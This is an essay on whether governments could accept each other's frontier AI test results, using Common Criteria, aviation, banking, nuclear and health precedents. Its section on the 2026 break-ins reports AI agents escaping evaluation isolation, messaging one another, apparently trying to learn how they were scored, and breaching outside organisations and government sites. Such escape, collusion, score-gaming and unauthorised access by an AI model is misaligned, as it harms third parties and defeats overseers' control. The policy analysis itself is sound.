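Few countries could send testers to a guarded American site for every new model. The rest would have to decide whether to trust someone else's report. A government may use the same method as its neighbour and still insist on repeating the test, because a shared method doesn't guarantee that every laboratory is competent or honest. The neighbour's testers may have misread the protocol, or they may work for a government that wants the model to pass.

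### What it takes to stop retesting

Mutual recognition agreements are meant to remove these doubts. They usually require an independent body to accredit each laboratory, which means confirming that its staff, equipment and procedures are good enough for a particular kind of test. The laboratory must also report its results in a common format. For the imagined cyber test, a foreign official would need to know the model version, the number of attempts at each network, the computing limit and the outcome of every attempt. Countries then send experts to check one another's testers and certifiers at work, and agree on when one country may stop accepting another's results.

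Countries take time to accept each other's test results, even for familiar products. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the American drug regulator did not finish assessing all the member states' inspectorates until July 2019.

When countries don't accept each other's test results, developers pay laboratory fees in each country and face a higher risk that a safe model will fail somewhere by mistake. Suppose a developer needs approval in ten countries, and each country's laboratory independently has a 5 percent chance of failing a safe model. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

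Repeating tests can catch errors. If a laboratory misses a dangerous capability 30 percent of the time, two laboratories working independently will both miss it only 9 percent of the time. A second government that accepts the first laboratory's report without repeating the test gets no such benefit. The benefit shrinks if both laboratories use the same flawed method, since they will tend to miss the same capabilities.

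### The Common Criteria

Governments have recognised one another's security tests of information technology since the late 1990s. They use the Common Criteria, a set of rules that ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, to evaluate products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. In March 2023, 18 national schemes could issue certificates, while the other participants could only accept them.

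The manufacturer first states what its product is supposed to protect against. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against those claims, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The certificate often includes an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly and considered more capable attackers, not that the product has more security features.

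| Level | What evaluators examine, in outline | Attacker they consider |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Whether the product works as its documents describe | Basic |
| EAL2–3 | Also its basic design, the manufacturer's own tests and, at EAL3, controls on development | Basic |
| EAL4 | Also its detailed design and source code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | Also a more rigorous description of the design | Moderate |
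| EAL6–7 | Also increasingly formal, mathematical evidence about the design | High |

Before a country can issue certificates that other countries accept, experts from those countries observe its certification body during real evaluations. The experts return periodically, and a body that no longer meets the requirements can lose its right to issue recognised certificates.

Under the arrangement of 2000, participants recognised certificates up to EAL4. They narrowed this in 2014. The German cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that the new arrangement covers certificates up to EAL2, or those based on a collaborative protection profile. Each profile sets out the security requirements for one type of product, such as network devices. Governments, manufacturers and laboratories write the profile and its tests together.

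The reasons were partly technical. Two products could both have EAL4 certificates even though their manufacturers had made quite different claims about them, so a buyer couldn't easily compare them. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement*, joint profiles were meant to make results comparable and reproducible, and to raise general security without much effect on prices or delivery times. All the participants supported the profiles when the committee met in Paris in September 2012, but two, which the statement doesn't name, objected to the EAL2 limit on everything else.

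Outside the joint profiles, the worldwide arrangement now stops at a level where evaluators consider only basic attacks, so it is of little use to a buyer who fears a skilled attacker. Under an agreement called SOG-IS, some European governments recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4 for products in general and up to EAL7 for smart cards and certain other hardware. The governments that accepted the most demanding foreign evaluations were therefore a smaller group with closer ties.

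The Common Criteria arrangement also has an exception for national security. A participant can refuse to accept a certificate if the product will protect classified information, but "in respect of that application only". A defence ministry can therefore retest a firewall for its secret network without casting doubt on the same firewall's use in a hospital. Because the exception is so narrow, the arrangement is still useful.

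Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its National Cyber Security Centre had concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and because few British companies wanted the certificates. It still accepts certificates from other countries. A government can therefore save money by relying on foreign testers if it trusts them and the stakes are modest.

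### China's separate scheme

China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but has not joined the recognition arrangement. A foreign manufacturer may therefore need a Chinese evaluation even if it already has a certificate based on the same criteria.

Milton writes in *How do China's Information Security Laws Affect You?* that China requires its own mark for information security products that state agencies use. In 2007 it announced that 13 types of security product would also need compulsory certification. Out-Law reported that after trade bodies protested, the government postponed the rule until May 2010 and limited it to products for government use. Suppliers still had to disclose encryption codes to a government panel, and foreign companies feared leaks to Chinese competitors.

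That same month, European officials and businesses discussed inviting China to join the arrangement, according to the European Chamber's *Conference Call with Members of SOGIS-MRA regarding China's Information Security Policies* (2010). China did not join, and its requirements later grew. In 2017 it published a list of network products that needed certification before being sold there, according to Inside Privacy's *Chinese authorities release catalog of network and cybersecurity products*.

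Chinese law does not rule out accepting foreign test results. The country's compulsory certification rules, available in the UN database FAOLEX, encourage mutual recognition "on the basis of equality and reciprocity" under signed agreements. The obstacle is a lack of trust in the people who handle the secrets, which a common test method for AI would not fix.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on one another for decisions with much higher stakes than approving a firewall. The manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft, and other countries usually examine selected parts of the design and accept the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. European and other regulators then approved it, relying largely on the FAA's work.

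The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, and Boeing added an automatic system called MCAS to keep the handling consistent, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). A Lion Air MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the aircraft's noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

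China and Indonesia grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still said its review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded it the next day, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two flights, and the United States followed a few hours later.

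The FAA then invited foreign regulators to examine its own work. The panel included NASA and authorities from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bellamy (2019). It delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), that October.

The panel found that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). The FAA knew too little about the system, and was too little involved in overseeing it, to judge Boeing's certification plans properly. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who carried out approval work for the FAA. AviationPros' *International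 Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* says that Boeing had, in effect, audited its own design.

Other regulators also decided for themselves when the aircraft could return. The FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020. Canada and the EU waited until January 2021, after separate reviews. The EU regulator had flown its own tests, and it allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by cutting the warning's power. China approved the modified aircraft in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

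These independent decisions did far more damage to the FAA's authority than to the shared standards. Regulators kept broadly the same airworthiness rules, and the EU and the United States kept their agreement on certification. Other countries' earlier reliance on the FAA had hidden a serious failure, because in accepting its certificate they had also accepted an assessment of MCAS that the FAA could not properly make.

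The FAA's caution had some justification, because on 12 March nobody had yet proved that the crashes had the same cause, and the regulators who acted first were partly guessing. National judgement also leaves room for politics. China's long delay overlapped with a trade dispute with Washington, and outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was about safety. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by letting a country suspend recognition at once, provided that it published its evidence within a fixed period and reviewed the decision.

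### Accrediting AI testers

Singapore has begun to build the first part of such a system. In May 2026 it announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI, after finding no clear definition of a qualified tester, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, runs the programme. The first five firms, including PwC Singapore and Resaro, received accreditation on 14 October, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

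The foundation checks a firm's finances and operations as well as its technical skill. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of test in which the firm has shown competence. A firm that can test a bank's chatbot would not automatically qualify to test a model on questions about viruses.

The AI Verify Foundation's accreditation programme is for firms that test applications, and it would need a lot of work before it could support recognition of frontier tests. *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee an AI system's safety, and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to the system. The programme also requires a commitment to business activity in Singapore. That may be reasonable for a domestic industry, but a German laboratory with no interest in the Singaporean market would have to seek recognition some other way.

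Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, one of the five firms, told The Straits Times that running standard test questions is only a start, and that proper testing has to fit the particular application, its tools and its data. He is probably right that this makes testing better, but the more a tester adapts a test to one customer, the harder it is for another country to compare the result with its own.

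In June 2026 Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, presented a road map meant to ensure that "assurance earned in one market can be recognised, understood and accepted in another" (Tan, 2026, *Singapore announces new road map to improve standards and conformance capabilities, partnerships*). The road map covers standards in general. For AI, Singapore and NIST have compared their frameworks and published how they correspond. AI Verify Foundation expects this to make it easier for businesses to meet their obligations in both countries, but it does not commit either government to accepting the other's test results.

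### Singapore's proposed standard

A foreign official also needs to be able to compare the report with others. Partly for this reason, Singapore is promoting ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for testing generative AI. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind and says it will make results more reproducible and comparable. SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, discussed the proposal in Singapore in April 2026, at a meeting with experts from the United States, Britain and China.

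The work had started earlier. Voting on the new project closed in June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the entry from the Serbian standards institute, ISS. The project started in September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the entry from the German institute, DIN. In the summer of 2026, ISO still listed the project at an early stage, with a working group draft. It is due to become a technical specification, a type of document that ISO publishes when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard.

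*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, from Britain's national standards body BSI (not the German cybersecurity agency with the same initials), describes what the planned document will contain. The document will explain what a good assessment should cover, but it will not directly set figures such as a "minimum number of prompts". Two laboratories could therefore both follow it and still report very different scores for the same model, as in the imagined cyber test.

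Its scope is also narrow for frontier testing. It covers systems that take in text and return text, so it would probably not cover an agent that breaks into networks with hacking tools. Its section on red teaming covers attacks through prompts but not others, such as corrupting the training data.

Two related documents may help more with test reports. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* describes a project on red teaming for all types of AI system, including procedures for recording and reporting what testers find. ISO and IEC have already published an overview of AI testing, which can help testers produce standardised records for audits and regulators, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2*.

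Even a perfect test report would soon be out of date. Recognised Common Criteria certificates last five years, but ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* observes that AI models now change weekly, so even annual certificates become outdated. An AI certificate would therefore have to name the exact version of the model. The ITU report also found that standards bodies' terms for risk and evidence only partly overlap, and that laboratories' protocols for deeper safety tests are rarely compatible.

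### Which results other countries could accept

Countries are much more likely to accept each other's results for some kinds of test than for others, so a single agreement covering every kind would probably fail. The judgements in the table are based on the precedents above.

| Type of result | Prospect of recognition abroad | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and management | Good | Auditors already certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, and the evidence is mostly ordinary records |
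| General reliability on published tasks | Fairly good | Another laboratory can repeat part of the test |
| Safeguards against harmful requests | Limited | Languages and laws differ, and people keep finding new attacks |
| Cyber capability | Poor for reassuring results | A low score may reflect weak testers, and the best tasks are often secret |
| Biological capability | Very poor outside a small group of allies | The questions and answers may themselves be dangerous |

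To check general reliability, a government could re-mark a random sample of answers instead of repeating the whole test. Suppose a foreign laboratory wrongly marked 20 of a model's 200 answers. An inspector who re-marked 20 answers chosen at random would have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one error. The inspector would need the records but no access to the model. This kind of check would be cheap enough for Kenya or Chile as well as Britain.

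It would work much less well for a cyber test in which the model showed no dangerous abilities. An inspector could confirm that the model failed in every recorded attempt, but not that it would also have failed with better testers. For the same reason, Common Criteria evaluators specify the skill of the attacker they have in mind. Countries could do something similar for AI by writing the cyber test together, fixing the tools and computing limits, and accrediting only laboratories that had found the full abilities of models already known to be dangerous.

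Governments could not copy the Common Criteria's security exception unchanged for frontier AI. For a firewall, the exception applies to one use in one secret network. A model that is good at hacking threatens the whole public, so a government could invoke national security to retest every release. Governments with close intelligence ties might still accept one another's results, as the SOG-IS members did for smart cards, but that would leave out India and most African countries.

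Alarming results should be easier to accept than reassuring ones. If a British laboratory records a model breaking into a simulated company, an American or Indian expert can read the transcript and confirm it, regardless of the testers' skill. A similar result on biological weapons would need tighter secrecy, but the laboratory could still warn other governments without sending them the model's answers. Countries could therefore agree to act on each other's warnings well before they agreed to accept each other's certificates.

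## What has brought reluctant states to comply

No international rule stops a government from ignoring a foreign warning about a model, and the US government opposes any new global body that might change that. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that Americans' own representatives would make their laws. "You should do the same for your people," he added, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

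Governments have made similar sovereignty claims about aircraft, banks, nuclear plants and diseases, and have often followed international standards anyway. They may have feared losing foreign customers, wanted to avoid a bad published review, or reacted to a serious accident. The reason affects how supporters of an AI testing standard can get countries to adopt it. If governments respond to lost sales, importing countries can make market access depend on compliance. If they respond to embarrassment, published graded reviews might be enough. If they respond only to accidents, supporters can do little except have a standard drafted before one happens.

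### The right to differ in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports under the Chicago Convention of 1944. A state may depart from any standard if it finds it impractical to comply or thinks a different rule is necessary. Under Article 38, as reproduced by UNHCR, the state must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO's council must tell every other state.

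The convention also protects other countries from that choice. Article 33 obliges states to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. An aircraft whose certificate records a shortfall needs permission from every country it enters. A government can therefore set its own rules at home, but other countries may refuse entry to its airlines' aircraft.

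The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began auditing all its members' safety oversight in 1999, and at first the public saw little of the results. By the end of 2006, only 87 of 189 members had agreed to let ICAO publish excerpts from their audits, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2007). States now accept publication when they sign the agreement for an audit, according to ICAO's website. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 states, or 97 percent of its members.

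The United States also restricts airlines from countries whose aviation authorities don't meet ICAO's standards. The FAA began checking foreign authorities after a foreign airline's accident in New York in 1990. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes how inspectors rate the authority, not the airlines, on eight elements such as its laws, staff training and surveillance of carriers. A country that fails on any element goes into Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't start new ones.

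After the FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add US routes, and US airlines had to stop selling tickets under their own names on Mexican-operated flights, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The three main Mexican carriers' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32 percent before the downgrade to about 27 percent in the first half of 2023, according to calculations in Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). The pandemic also disrupted travel in this period and may explain part of the decline.

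Mexico changed its law in response to the FAA's findings. Congress published reforms on 20 May 2021 to bring the law closer to ICAO's requirements, according to JD Supra. A later set, meant to recover the top rating, let the aviation authority punish operators that broke safety rules and required airlines to improve crew training (Mexico Business News' *SEGOB Implements New Measures to Regain Category 1 Airspace*). The FAA sent experts to help and restored the rating in September 2023.

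Thailand had a similar experience in March 2015, when ICAO informed governments that an audit had found a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* defines this term as inadequate supervision by the state, not necessarily a fault in any airline. Japan blocked new flights from Thailand before ICAO announced the finding publicly, and South Korea considered doing the same, according to The Jakarta Post (2015). The United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating.

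The Thai government split its aviation department into three organisations (Creedy, 2017, *Thailand expects aviation boost after removal of safety "red flag"*). Its new regulator, CAAT, rechecked the country's airlines with advice from British, French and Japanese experts. ICAO lifted its safety warning about Thailand in October 2017 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017, *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'*).

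The effects of the review and the penalty cannot be cleanly separated in either case. The auditors showed foreign governments where the problem was, and the lost routes made it expensive for Mexico and Thailand to leave it unfixed. The damage seems typical, since *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) cites earlier research that also found that downgrades harm the aviation sector.

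But both countries needed access to larger markets. Few governments were in a position to freeze American airlines' routes because they disliked the FAA's work. Governments did ground the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA, but that was a single aircraft type, and they acted after two of the planes had crashed.

### Grades for bank regulators

Bank regulators have mostly had to rely on embarrassment to get reluctant states to comply. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its decisions have no legal force, but its members commit to adopting its standards in their own rules. The most important standards concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose money.

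Since 2012, experts from other member countries have compared each member's rules with the Basel text. They assess how much each gap changes the capital banks must hold, and publish one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. A government can fix problems before it is graded. China's regulator amended its rules during its 2013 review, and China was then graded compliant.

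In December 2014 the reviewers gave the EU a worse grade, materially non-compliant, although they found 12 of the 14 parts of its rules compliant or largely compliant. They gave the lowest grade to its rules on counterparty risk, the danger that the other party to a contract will not pay. EU law exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives sold to governments, pension funds and non-financial companies. The exemption made it cheaper for European manufacturers to protect themselves against risks such as a change in the exchange rate.

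The EU still had that exemption when it revised its banking law in 2024. No important foreign market shut out European banks over the grade, so the EU could tolerate the criticism. The review still helped outsiders see that a European bank's capital ratio might look better than a Canadian bank's partly because of differences in the rules.

Members have also been slow to apply the last part of Basel III, the rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. They agreed on it in December 2017 and planned to start in January 2022, but delayed the start by a year during the pandemic. In July 2023, American regulators published a proposal that would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent. After a fierce campaign by the banks, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced a milder plan in September 2024 that would have raised requirements for the biggest banks by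 about 9 percent. The regulators had adopted neither plan by the end of 2025.

The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks, first to 2026 and then to 2027, so that its banks would not face stricter requirements than their American competitors. Britain put off its own version to 2027, also because of the uncertainty in Washington.

Competition therefore gave Mexican airlines a reason to want their government to comply, since they lost business when it fell short of a standard, whereas American banks could hope to gain business while their government delayed. AI developers often make the bankers' argument, that a country which tests more strictly than its rivals will fall behind. A testing standard will need importing countries to restrict untested models, so that developers lose business if their government falls short, as the Mexican airlines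 did.

### Nuclear safety after two accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had told other countries about the accident. By the end of September governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards.

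States took much longer to agree on rules for preventing nuclear accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, leaves responsibility for each plant with the state where it stands. The convention sets only general duties, such as having an independent regulator. Every three years each party reports on its plants, answers written questions from the others and defends the report at a meeting. The convention imposes no fines, and the debates are confidential. The United States, Russia, China and nearly every other country with nuclear power joined on these terms.

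After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Yukiya Amano, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), suggested that the agency's experts review reactors chosen at random. The IAEA's member states agreed only to encourage voluntary reviews.

Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment to the convention. Designers of new plants would have to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and operators of existing plants would have to upgrade them towards the same goal. Opponents, including the United States, warned that ratification would take years and leave the parties under different rules in the meantime. Rebuilding old reactors would also be very expensive.

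At a conference in February 2015, the parties dropped the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It repeats the goal for new plants but calls for only "reasonably practicable" improvements to old ones. It is not binding, though governments agreed to cover it in their regular reports. The EU had already made a similar goal legally binding on its members in 2014.

Chernobyl and Fukushima thus led states to warn each other of accidents and discuss their nuclear plants, but not to let foreigners decide how to build them. Chernobyl probably changed more than Fukushima because its fallout landed on other countries that had received no warning. Those countries had an obvious reason to demand notice, and a duty to give it placed little burden on a careful government.

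### The health rules that the United States rejected

COVID-19 suggests that accidents alone are not enough to produce strong international rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The WHO's binding International Health Regulations already required states to report an event within 24 hours of judging that it may be an international emergency. But the WHO could neither punish states for reporting late nor send investigators without their permission.

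The Biden administration proposed the first amendments in January 2022. The WHO's members adopted a different, broader set by consensus in June 2024. These amendments created a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency, set up a committee to help countries apply the rules, and promised fairer access to medical products.

On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, the Trump administration rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments would interfere with America's sovereign right to make its own health policy. The amendments give the WHO no power to order a lockdown or a vaccination campaign. They took effect that September for the countries that had not rejected them.

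The United States lost no market by refusing, and the WHO had no compulsory published reviews that might have embarrassed the US government. A country can also lose business by following the health rules. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa. Another country that finds a new variant might well hesitate to report it.

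A testing standard for AI could create the same problem. If importers ban a model as soon as its home country reports an alarming score, a government with a valuable AI industry has a reason to test badly or keep the score secret. The American aviation ratings avoid this because they penalise a state for weak supervision, not for having an accident. Importers of AI could likewise reserve the heaviest penalties for countries that fail to test or report. They would still restrict a dangerous model, but a country that reported it honestly would lose only that model's sales.

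### What importing countries could do about AI

AI is easier to regulate than aviation in one respect, because it has few developers. Belfield thinks international governance could focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. A standard could therefore cover nearly all frontier models if two governments cooperated.

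The same concentration makes a refusal more damaging. If Mexico had ignored ICAO, nearly all airlines would still have operated under adequate supervision, whereas an AI standard that the United States ignores would not apply to most of the leading models. Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat, told Politico that other countries' efforts would have limited effect without the United States, where many of the laboratories are (Digi24's *SUA resping „controlului global” al inteligenței artificiale*).

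Belfield proposes using access to advanced chips as an incentive to comply. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules for frontier developers, and countries without certification could not import the chips. This would put pressure on a Gulf state that wanted to build a large data centre, but little on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when it was reasonable to expect the US government to lead such a scheme.

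The EU has had some success using access to its market as leverage. American developers must follow the AI Act to sell general-purpose models there, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the American industry has therefore promised a foreign regulator that it will evaluate its riskiest models.

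Several of these companies, however, have asked for a common standard, and they are not the main obstacle to one. Mexico's airlines lost money, and the government could end their losses by reforming its regulator. A European penalty on American models would likewise hurt the developers, but they would then have to persuade the White House to release models to foreign testers or publish its testing framework. They might instead ask the White House to threaten Europe. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

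A ban would also hurt the country that imposed it. When Mexican airlines could not add flights, other airlines could carry the passengers. But a European bank that lost the best model for finding flaws in its software might have no equal substitute, and criminals would be under no such restriction.

Europe could impose a milder penalty modeled on the FAA's approach. It could let its companies keep using the models they already had, but admit no new version from a country whose testers did not follow the common method. The penalty would have little effect at first and more with each release. It would be least effective against developers that publish their weights, because anyone could still download the new version.

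The American market might have a similar effect on Chinese developers, at least on those that want American business customers. But the United States has no public frontier test for them to pass.

### What a published review could do

Governments could review each other's AI testing without asking for access to a model. Experts from several countries would check an institute's written procedures and a sample of its records against an agreed method, then publish a grade. The United States might receive a good grade for NIST's public guidance and a poor one for the secret framework it uses in cyber testing.

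Governments could start with a simpler step, a register of differences like the one under Article 38. If the agreed method required ten attempts at each network and an American laboratory allowed only one, the US government would file the difference without having to justify it. A British official would then know that a low American score might understate the danger. This fits Kratsios's principle that each country should regulate for itself, because nobody could order a government to change its rules.

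Some governments would file nothing, as many have done at ICAO, and others would file but carry on as before. Europe's experience with Basel suggests that a government can tolerate a bad grade for a decade if an important domestic group benefits from the rule that earned it. A review would have more effect if buyers used it, for example if hospitals or insurers accepted only models from countries with good grades.

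AI tests may also change faster than reviewers can assess them. Bank regulators can review rules that change slowly, but an AI institute may replace its tasks and software several times in the more than two years the FAA took to restore Mexico's rating. Reviewers would have to grade lasting practices, such as whether the institute keeps complete records and publishes its computing limits.

### The break-ins of 2026

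In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation run by OpenAI, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

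At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after revealing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

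AI companies changed how they acted and what they asked for. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Two weeks later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for common global standards for testing models, as Digi24 reported.

The American government's position on international standards did not visibly change. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". Kratsios repeated the refusal the next day. He presented the government's testing work with developers as part of the American alternative, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described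 the administration and its allies as "lonely" in wanting development to accelerate without ground rules. A month later the administration declined to join the G7 testing group.

Washington did act on incidents themselves. In September it agreed with China on a channel for reporting them, and in October the Super Intelligence Force told American developers to report theirs. It also got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the break-ins had some influence. The administration had ordered its voluntary testing programme on 2 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and models' hacking skills were improving fast enough to worry officials anyway.

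Other governments became more ambitious. At Seoul in 2024 they had mostly relied on companies' voluntary commitments, but in September 2026 Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the approach to climate change. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to align their technical standards and agree on a global framework "at an early date", according to The Irish Times. China had supported the UN before, so Fu's request is weak evidence that it changed its mind. The United States had also cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, which may have alarmed the middle powers as much as the break-ins did.

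The pattern resembles the response to Chernobyl, when governments first agreed to warn each other. But the pressure in 2026 was much weaker, because no deaths were reported, the companies disclosed much of what happened themselves, and they could promise to fix the problem. A break-in that shut hospitals in several countries would be a better test of whether accidents lead governments to act on AI.

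Because several of the incidents happened during tests, a government that wants to keep foreign evaluators away from its models can now argue that a careless laboratory might release an attack on the internet. The remedy is to include rules for isolating the model in the standard's test method. Even a government that rejects every common threshold has a reason to support those rules, since its own networks could be attacked during a test run elsewhere.

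### Terms for leaving

Governments may be more willing to join an agreement if they know how they can leave it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this for a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train a model. He treats preserving sovereignty as a requirement of good design. Assessments of AI can change quickly, and a state that has no lawful way to leave may cheat instead.

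Finke compares arms control, disarmament and environmental treaties. None of those he surveyed lists conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has done its job. They mostly regulate how one state may leave:

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, after a minimum term | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later |
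| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months, with a statement of extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months, with a statement of extraordinary events | No state has used the clause |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the first three years | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

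Disputes can arise even when a treaty has an exit clause. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. A state may also stay in a treaty and ignore its duties, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly violated the biological weapons convention.

Finke recommends a five-year term for the AI treaty. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Any state could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

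He derives the four months from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when its rival started building could respond in time. The period would have to change if construction became faster.

Governments give up much less under a testing standard than under a limit on training, so the standard could allow an easier exit. It would still need a notice period, because otherwise a government could leave on the day a model it favoured failed. If testers receive each model 30 days before its planned release and the notice period is four months, a state that gave notice on the first day of testing would remain bound until about three months after the planned release date, so withdrawing would not get a failed model released without a long delay.

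Finke expects states to care less about sovereignty if they believe strongly in the danger, as they did when they accepted nuclear inspectors. His proposal assumes that signatories fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Trump's speech to the UN suggests that his administration does not fear AI that much. An agreement it might sign would need to make leaving easy, and its duties would probably need to be light enough that leaving would bring little benefit.

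### One agency or many institutes

Belfield's International AI Agency would be modelled on the IAEA and have the power to monitor how countries supervised their developers. The September call also raised the possibility of a central institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports most of that call but prefers to strengthen and connect many separate institutes. He says leaders of more than 30 countries had signed the call by mid-October.

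His model is the internet, where different organisations write technical standards, allocate addresses and manage domain names, and none is in charge of everything. Internet security developed in a similar way, without needing a global authority. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, specialists set up a response centre in the United States. Other networks and countries then formed their own teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting them so they could exchange information.

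Komaitis proposes that AI institutes share methods, evidence and incident reports, use common evaluation standards, and obtain accreditation to show that they can handle sensitive models. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a failure in a local language that a laboratory in California would miss. Komaitis understands digital sovereignty partly as a country's ability to judge which risks to accept. On that view, a government that wants more sovereignty needs more testing expertise and comparable results from abroad.

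Washington would find this version easier to accept than a central agency, since it already belongs to the Network and objects mainly to global governance. This version would also survive a member's departure better, because the British and Japanese institutes could keep using the same method and records if the American institute left.

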